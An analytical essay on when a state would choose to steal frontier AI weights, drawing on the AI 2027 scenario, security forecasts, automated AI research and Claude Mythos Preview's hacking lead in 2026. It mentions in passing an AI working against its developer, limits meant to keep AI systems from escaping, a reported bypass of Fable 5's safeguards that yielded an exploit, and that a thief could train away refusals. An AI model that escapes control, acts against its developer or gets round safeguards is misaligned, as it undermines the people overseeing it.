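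The theft also serves the plot. Lifland told AXRP that China is close behind OpenBrain because of the theft, and that this makes it hard for the company to decide whether to slow down when signs later appear that its AI is working against it. There may have been good reasons to expect a theft in early 2027, but a story about a close race needed one around then.

### How fast security improves

The security assumptions come mainly from *Security Forecast*, a supplement by Romeo Dean, another of the writers (Dean, 2025). It adapts RAND's security levels by adding a probability and a time limit. A developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of preventing the corresponding attacker from stealing a frontier model's weights in under two months. A developer could meet this standard and still lose its weights to a theft that took three months.

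An attacker can do much of the work of breaking in before the model exists, but it can't start copying the weights until the model does. The time limit therefore restricts even a state that has had a foothold for years. Dean accounts for this by tying the required copying rate to the model's size.

The supplement gives these estimates for the period around the theft:

- American developers stay at level 2 until 2026, when the growing value of their lead over China persuades them to reach level 3.
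- The American government learns of the theft within a month. (In the story it learns almost immediately.)
- Moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months, even as a top government priority.
- About 0.5% of the leading American company's employees with access to important secrets are leaking them to China at the start, rising to 1% in 2026.

Dean expects about 2,000 employees to have such access in 2026, so 1% would be 20 people. He based the starting rate on the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The estimate matters a great deal to the timing of the theft, because a state with no informants might hear of Agent-2 only after OpenBrain had released or replaced it.

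Dean also drew on anonymous polls in which security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and thought that developers would probably need government help to reach SL5. Their agreement makes a theft more plausible but gives little indication of whether a state would take the first good model or wait.

OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by December 2027. If the strongest defences take 12 months to build, as estimated, a government that begins serious work on security only after the February theft can't finish them before then unless AI speeds up the work.

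If China had stolen Agent-1 in mid-2026 and the United States had responded with the same urgency, OpenBrain could have reached level 5 by mid-2027, before its most powerful models existed. By waiting, China also avoided alarming the defender. But the theft of a weaker model might not have persuaded the government to pay for such an effort, and we can't tell from the story whether it would have.

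### Whether China would steal only once

After the February theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast outside connections to its data centres. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, so another theft like the first would now take more than three months. The restriction is only a small burden on the company. It would not reliably stop a top-priority state operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect one in advance.

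In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its writers said the choice between one theft and several had been a toss-up. He found it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and remembered two main reasons for leaving this out. First, OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, make it take much longer to prepare. Second, China was only two to three months behind through 2027, so it would gain too little from another theft to justify the extra difficulty and preparation.

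If a theft takes three months and the model is two months ahead of China's own, China could match it sooner by continuing its research. But in the scenario, a month's lead matters more in 2027 than in 2025. By August 2027, two months is the difference between speeding up research tenfold and 25-fold. China's leaders reconsider at that point, and the more cautious among them suggest trying harder to steal the weights again instead of acting against Taiwan.

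A researcher who had commented on the draft expected a second theft. He guessed that China would have stolen the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights too, though he still found a single theft plausible. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and thieves might be able to compress a model further than the writers had assumed. He also thought the security forecast had neglected distillation.

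He pointed out that only three main models appear before OpenBrain's security becomes very good, so a state that stole twice would already have most of them. Operations that take months can happen only a few times in such a short period. Even an attacker that can steal repeatedly therefore has to choose its targets.

If he was right, the hackers in mid-2026 were too pessimistic about being able to steal a second model, and the case for waiting was weaker than their leaders thought. China might have stolen Agent-1 and still had a reasonable chance of stealing Agent-2.

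Both sides of this disagreement assume that developers will limit outgoing data only moderately. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has much tighter limits. Its data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios. This is mainly meant to keep AI systems from escaping, but it would also stop a thief who relied on the network.

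### The scenario and the events of 2026

The scenario's writers have since compared it with real events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the expected pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

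At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it places 15 months after publication would happen after 20 months. The Chinese leaders' debate would then move from mid-2026 to about December 2026, and the theft of Agent-2 would happen in about September 2027. The lack of any publicly known theft of frontier weights by December 2026 is therefore no evidence against the scenario.

A clearer difference is that China has not merged its AI companies or made acquiring computing power a top priority, as it does in the story in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of either by August, though they noted that they were not experts on China. In the story, the merger gives China a single organisation with enough chips to use a stolen model. Without such an organisation, an intelligence service would have to share the weights with competing companies, which would make the theft harder to hide, or give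 them to a group with fewer chips. Either would make the weights less valuable, so a government that had not yet decided to race would have less reason to risk retaliation by stealing them.

The estimate of China's position has held up better. Lifland and colleagues still thought 12% was a reasonable figure for China's share of computing power. On a combined measure of many benchmarks, its best models were about four months behind the American ones, compared with six months in the story, but Lifland and colleagues suspected the true gap was larger.

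Security has improved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Lifland and colleagues did not think OpenAI or Anthropic deserved an SL3 grade, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though they said the weights alone might be better protected. The Financial Times's sources gave a similar grade in December. A real Chinese government would therefore face weaker defences than the fictional one. That makes immediate theft easier, but it favours waiting only if Beijing expects the defences to stay weak.

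A state that waits also has to guess how long the wait will be, and the forecasts of AI 2027's writers show how hard that is. AI 2027 is set in that year because its writers thought it was among the likeliest for superhuman AI, not because they thought such AI would probably arrive by then. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work later moved from 2028 to 2030. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had expected slower progress from the start, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards its view during 2025 and back again in early 2026.

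Such changes matter to a state that has access but is waiting to use it, because it could lose that access in any extra year. The fictional Chinese leaders had to wait only about seven months for Agent-2, and informants inside OpenBrain told them when it had arrived.

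## Automated AI research as the mark of the decisive model

A model is decisive if having it would change the balance between rival states in a way that having an earlier or later model would not. It has to give its owner an advantage that a rival can't cancel by getting the next model a few months later, so being the best model of its day is not enough. In the most developed proposal, the decisive model is the first that can do most AI research itself, which is roughly what the fictional Chinese leaders in AI 2027 wait for.

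*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such a model. A company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. No publicly known model passes. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

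### How a short lead could become a long one

Suppose two developers improve at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader then finishes a model that makes its research four times as fast. Its rival needs three more months to build an equivalent, and in that time the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress. In general, if research runs *m* times as fast, a lead of *L* months becomes *m* × *L* months of ordinary progress.

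If the rival's research then speeds up fourfold as well, the gap stops growing. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, because it can now do a year's ordinary work in three months, but its best model remains a year of ordinary progress behind the leader's. If the leader's newer models have sped up its research again in the meantime, the gap keeps widening.

It is unclear whether a year is enough to be decisive. The average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models has not overturned the balance of power between the two countries, and a 12-month gap is not obviously different in kind. At ten times the speed, the same three months would be worth two and a half years, which is more plausibly decisive. The argument therefore depends on a large speed-up, one that keeps growing, or a militarily useful ability that appears within the gap.

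### What a stolen copy changes

Theft removes the rival's wait for its own research model, but it does not supply the chips to run thousands of copies or to test their ideas. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much this matters:

speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

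A thief with one fifth of the leader's computing power would do research at 0.2^0.45, or 48%, of the leader's speed, even if the stolen model accelerated the thief's researchers as much as it does the leader's. When the leader works at four times the ordinary pace, the thief works at 1.9 times. The table applies this to the earlier example, counting progress in months at the ordinary pace, starting from the level of the first research model.

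| Three months after the leader finishes the model | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Theft on the first day, equal computing power | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Theft on the first day, one fifth of the computing power | 12 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Theft after two months, one fifth of the computing power | 12 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

An immediate theft halves the gap for the thief with fewer chips. After that, the leader's advantage still grows every month by about two months of progress at the ordinary pace. These figures may overstate the thief's progress, because it also needs chips to run the AI researchers. If its chip shortage also cut their work to a fifth, its research would run at only 0.8 times the ordinary pace.

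A model can therefore be decisive for its developer but not for a thief. The thief's share of computing power depends partly on organisation, since a national project that pooled China's chips would compare much better with a single American developer than any one Chinese company does. A thief could also steal research methods along with the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably obtain the training method and possibly the weights.

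### How much AI speeds up research today

Developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the result is a reason to be careful with developer surveys.

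Anthropic has published the most internal data. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a demanding interpretation of that answer, in which AI is as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

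Kwa tried to estimate how much more productive researchers are when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that each researcher is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than necessary, or code that hardly matters. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast, because they would have no more chips than before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

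METR later studied overall progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, chips and hiring, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

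The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's rate of improvement since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

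Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its overall judgement. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. That is compatible with METR's result, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

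Other developers report heavy use of AI but give no comparable estimate of overall progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) says that AI writes over 75% of production code at Google, but that only 11.9% of code changes there involve little human interaction.

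The work left to humans is largely judging what to try. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

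Models can already do impressive research when humans supply the goal. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So existing models are still far from doing most AI research themselves, though they do far more of it than they did a year ago.

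### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A one-time speed-up gives the leader a fixed advantage. The compounding argument is much stronger if each model helps build one that is better at research, which then speeds up work on the next. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, points out that a better tool would also produce faster but steady progress, so the steady rise in Anthropic's scores can't establish a feedback loop. METR saw no clear sign of continuous acceleration in those scores, but wrote that some of the redacted evidence made such acceleration more plausible.

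Forethought, a research organisation, has done the most detailed work on such a loop. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips. Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research the same chips can do. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because the easy improvements come first, but twice as much research now gets done each month. The time for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times the time for the one before:

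- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson thought the evidence on past software progress suggested that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also considered the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. If progress were that fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If *r* is below 1, the leader slows as it advances, and a rival with a similar model gradually catches up.

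Critics object that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If AI made nine tenths of the research process instantaneous but the rest took as long as before, research would be only ten times as fast. Eth and Davidson considered two such limits, the months needed to train a new model and the cost of experiments, and argued that developers might find ways around both.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strictest views of bottlenecks, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, which he had always found more plausible. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, which would slow progress if developers could not keep scaling up training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck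 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The same limits imply that AI may already be helping researchers more than the overall pace suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, because it is only one source of progress. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better software, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easy improvements run out sooner. Under Greenblatt's formula, speeding up labour 3.5 times is enough to double the pace, so the estimate depends heavily on the model of research.

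Forecasts differ even more. After METR's report, every forecaster in Lifland and colleagues' update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tests. At a success rate of 80%, the tasks AI can complete are 33 times as long in estimates based on METR's tests as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. He also found that the gap is growing. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt an early date for full automation, but METR's main finding is about the speed of progress rather than the length of tasks.

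### Whether one model would stand out

AI may take over research so gradually that no single model marks the change. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by September 2026, by the company's own measure. A model that leads 45% will follow, then perhaps one that leads 60%. Only the 60% model would do "most" of the work, but a thief would benefit from stealing either one.

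Sudden jumps are possible, and Mythos Preview looked like one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. With Anthropic's internal models included, the data look more like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. An attacker without a source inside the company could therefore mistake a model for the peak while capabilities are still rising.

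A large jump in ability can also happen without automated research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos's jump in ability. A state that chose its target by test scores might steal a strong model produced by human research rather than the model that automates research.

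Gradual progress weakens the idea of a single decisive model more than it weakens the argument that a lead compounds. If research speeds up in small steps over a year, from twice the ordinary pace to four times, a three-month lead becomes more valuable throughout that year. A state would benefit from stealing a model during that year, but which model it stole would matter less.

### Advantage from widespread use

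*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the advantage comes from building useful products and changing organisations to use them. This work happens outside the developer's laboratory and is slower than progress in AI methods. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, a country with a model a year ahead of its rival's may get little from the lead before the rival has a similar model.

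The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that leading economies rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than by dominating the newest industry. The United States overtook Britain partly because it had enough engineers to spread new machinery widely. Stealing a model would not give a country such a workforce. If Ding is right, China's effort to spread cheap models that are good enough could matter more than any theft.

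Anthropic accepts part of this in its account of self-improving AI, conceding that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use and that automated research would not immediately change industrial production. But an AI developer can adopt its own model much faster than an economy can. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even so, staff could not read everything the agents produced, so human attention became the bottleneck.

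A state's hackers could also use a stolen model without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The adoption argument is therefore strongest against claims that one model will decide economic power, and weaker against claims about research or cyberattacks. Only a very large research lead would overcome slow adoption everywhere else.

### Danger from any model above a line

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, worries most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible. For that purpose, it hardly matters if the developer releases a better model a few months later, because a model that can help build a biological weapon can still do so when it is no longer at the frontier.

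Automated AI research may be only one of several thresholds that make a model decisive. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain nothing from help with known weapons, while a terrorist group that bought stolen weights might gain a lot.

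### Three ways the value of models could change

These views differ on how much each successive model is worth to a thief. In the table below, a state can steal only once across four model generations. The discount factor is 0.9 per generation, and the state's access has a 90% chance of surviving from one generation to the next, so each generation of waiting reduces the expected value by 19%. The values are illustrative.

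| Pattern | Value of generations 1 to 4 | Expected value if the state plans to steal 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One peak | 1, 1, 10, 1 | 1.0, 0.8, **6.6**, 0.5 |
| Steady growth | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.0, 1.6, 2.6, **4.3** |
| Lasting plateau | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 1.0, **8.1**, 6.6, 5.3 |

With one peak, waiting for the third generation is clearly best, and it remains best even if the chance of keeping access falls to 50%. But the state has to recognise the peak. If it steals one generation too early or too late, it does worse than if it had stolen the first model.

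If the value of models grows steadily, waiting is better only while the state can count on keeping its access. If the chance of keeping access from one generation to the next falls to 50%, the expected values of stealing the first, second, third and fourth models become 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the state should steal the first. If access is durable, a state that misjudges the end of the race by one generation loses much less than it would by missing a single peak in value.

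On a plateau, the state should wait for the first model above the line and steal it immediately, because later models add nothing for its purpose and further delay risks losing its access. If the developer protects its newest model but neglects older ones above the line, the state can still get everything it needs by stealing one of those.

Even if AI improves steadily, the value of stealing the newest research model could peak and then fall, because a thief needs time to benefit from faster research. Suppose a race lasts 12 months, and new models at months 0, 3, 6 and 9 let a thief do research at 1.5, 2, 4 and 6 times its ordinary pace. Stealing the first model when it appears would give the thief 6 extra months of progress by the end of the race, and the later models would give it 9, 18 and 15. The third is the best to steal, although the fourth is more capable. Even a state that knew exactly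 how good every model was could choose the wrong one if it didn't know when the race would end.

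## Claude Mythos Preview and how long its lead lasted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. No other model that year came as close to being publicly identified as strategically special. A state with one chance to steal a model might well have used it on this one. The events of the next eight months give some idea of whether that would have been a mistake.

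### From restricted release to export controls

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for defenders. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

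That took nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems that redirect most hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got the new model's general abilities without most of its hacking skill.

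On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

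Accounts of the reason for the order differ. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, traces it to an Amazon report on a way around the safeguards that reportedly gave access to Mythos 5, which made the White House worry that China could get access too. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and only got it to identify some flaws and write one demonstration exploit. Anthropic also says that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the bypass gave China no capability that a Chinese model didn't already have.

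The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared it for broad release on about 8 July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still had not published its framework for such releases, so outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

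Government review can lengthen the time between a model's completion and its public release, when theft is the only way to copy it.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The most thorough outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

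Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, meaning that at the earlier pace of progress, the best models would have reached its score in about November 2026. This is different from a seven-month lead over a rival. By the same measure, its lead over GPT-5.5 was closer to four months, and because the intervals overlap, it may have been smaller.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had seen no lead at all. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference between them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, then found that GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's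 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Epoch's seven-month figure mostly reflects skill at exploiting known flaws. The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In April, disclosures of serious flaws across 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

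A test on curl, heavily audited software that transfers data between computers, supports this doubt. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

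A thief would therefore have gained mainly a faster way to build exploits. That would help a state with few skilled exploit writers more than one that already employs some of the world's best, though even that state could attack more targets at once.

### How quickly others caught up

Anthropic itself overtook Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at hacking. In one set of long attack exercises, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

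Later in June, Axios reported that an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised hacking model, was beating Mythos 5 on key tests. So Mythos Preview's lead over other American models had lasted less than three months, at least on those tests.

Chinese developers took longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best models with freely downloadable weights four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as American models from November 2025 and February 2026. AISI warned that these results did not show how soon open models would match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

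Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

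Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: crash a program, given a description of its flaw | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards taking over Chrome's code engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
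| ExploitGym: working exploits built in six hours, from 869 flaws | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column Fable 5, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the same scores to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is more plausible, because Fable 5 would have routed many of these tasks to Opus 4.8, which scored far lower on two of the tests. Z.ai apparently tested the Chinese models itself and took some of the American models' scores from elsewhere, so small differences mean little. On ExploitBench, though, its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those the British and American governments obtained.

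GLM-5.3's narrow win on CyberGym is weak evidence of which model is ahead, since Epoch AI thought models had already nearly reached the maximum score on that test. The two exploit tests are more informative, and GLM-5.3 was clearly behind on those. In six hours it built about half as many working exploits as Mythos 5.

Even so, Z.ai had narrowed the gap quickly. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos 5 by 53.6 percentage points in June, and GLM-5.3 trailed it by 23.6 in August. Both versions have the same base model, so all of the improvement came from further training. Axios reported that this training included practising hacking tasks in controlled environments.

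The gap was also smaller in ordinary programming. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 78% on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, second to Fable 5's 88%. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights after two weeks of safety checks with selected partners. Anyone with enough chips could then run a model better at building exploits than Opus 4.8.

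Mythos Preview therefore led publicly known Chinese models in building exploits for more than four months, and GLM-5.3 had not ended that lead. In June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If he was right, the lead lasted less than nine months.

### Reasons to doubt this measure of the lead

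China may have better models than the ones it has published. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that this was "quite possible" and that Americans were arrogant to assume otherwise. ChinaTalk asked four of its contributors how likely Beijing was to keep a Mythos-level model for its own use, and their answers ranged from 10% to 45%. If such a model already existed in April, Chinese intelligence had little reason to steal Mythos Preview, and the public test scores overstate the lead.

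Daniel Remler, of the Washington think tank CNAS, objects to measuring the lead at all. In *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), he argues that American policy should depend on what Chinese models can do, however far they trail. A Chinese model that can run a hacking campaign by itself is a threat even if an American one is better. He thinks focusing on rankings makes policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

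His argument also applies to a thief's choice of model. A state doesn't need the best model to break into small, badly defended networks. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI took as evidence that it could attack such networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. But by July China had a usable model for this purpose without stealing one, although it still lacked one that could reliably attack a well-protected browser.

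Mythos Preview may also have been less of a break with the past than its announcement suggested. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy research group IAPS, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already brought a notable jump in hacking ability in February. IAPS still wanted governments to treat Mythos as an urgent security risk, but as part of an accelerating trend. On that view, another such jump was likely to follow, so a state with only one chance to steal a model had reason to hesitate.

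### What a thief would have gained

Stealing Mythos Preview would have been most useful before most people had heard of it. A state with a source at Anthropic or one of the early partners could have taken it weeks before the announcement, when the partners had barely begun to repair the flaws it was finding. If Tang's forecast is right, a theft on 7 April would have put China almost nine months ahead of its own developers, compared with less than seven months for a theft on 9 June and about four and a half for one on 14 August.

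The advantage also shrank. In the six-hour exploit test, Mythos 5 built more than six times as many exploits as GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model in June, but fewer than twice as many as GLM-5.3. By late August, a Chinese thief would have been risking its access to steal an improvement on a model that was already free.

Fable 5's public release did little to reduce the value of stealing a model for use in hacking. The systems that block dangerous requests are separate from the model, so a thief would not get them with a stolen copy, and could train away any refusals the model had learned. Stealing Fable 5's weights would therefore be about as useful as stealing Mythos 5's. The release probably also made theft easier, because Anthropic had to run the model on many more machines to serve the public. The June export controls restricted customers, so they would not have stopped an intruder who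 could already reach the weights.

Running the stolen model would have been expensive. Anthropic priced it at $125 per million output tokens for Glasswing participants, or 12.5 cents per thousand, while RAND had estimated half a cent per thousand for running a model in 2024. Anthropic's price presumably includes a profit, but a model this expensive to run would still use up a good part of a small supply of chips. A thief would do best to run it on a few valuable targets and keep the exploits it produced. Since secretly held flaws often survive for years, those exploits could remain useful long after the model had lost its lead.

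### How the choice would look in December

Suppose a state had one chance to steal a model and used it in April to take Mythos Preview. By December its copy would be well out of date, since Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5 and then, by October, to Mythos 5.1. The theft would have given the state several months of better hacking and perhaps a stock of exploits, but it would have come too early if the state wanted a lasting change in the balance of power.

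A state that held back in April would probably still have had access in December. If its access had an 80% chance of surviving a year, it had an 86% chance of surviving those eight months. If the state could steal only once, waiting was the better choice as long as the later theft would be worth at least 1.16 times as much as one in April (1 divided by 0.86, ignoring any preference for earlier gains). That condition is easy to meet if models keep becoming more valuable to a thief. But if each new model brings only another temporary lead of about the same length, the state would have done better to steal in April.

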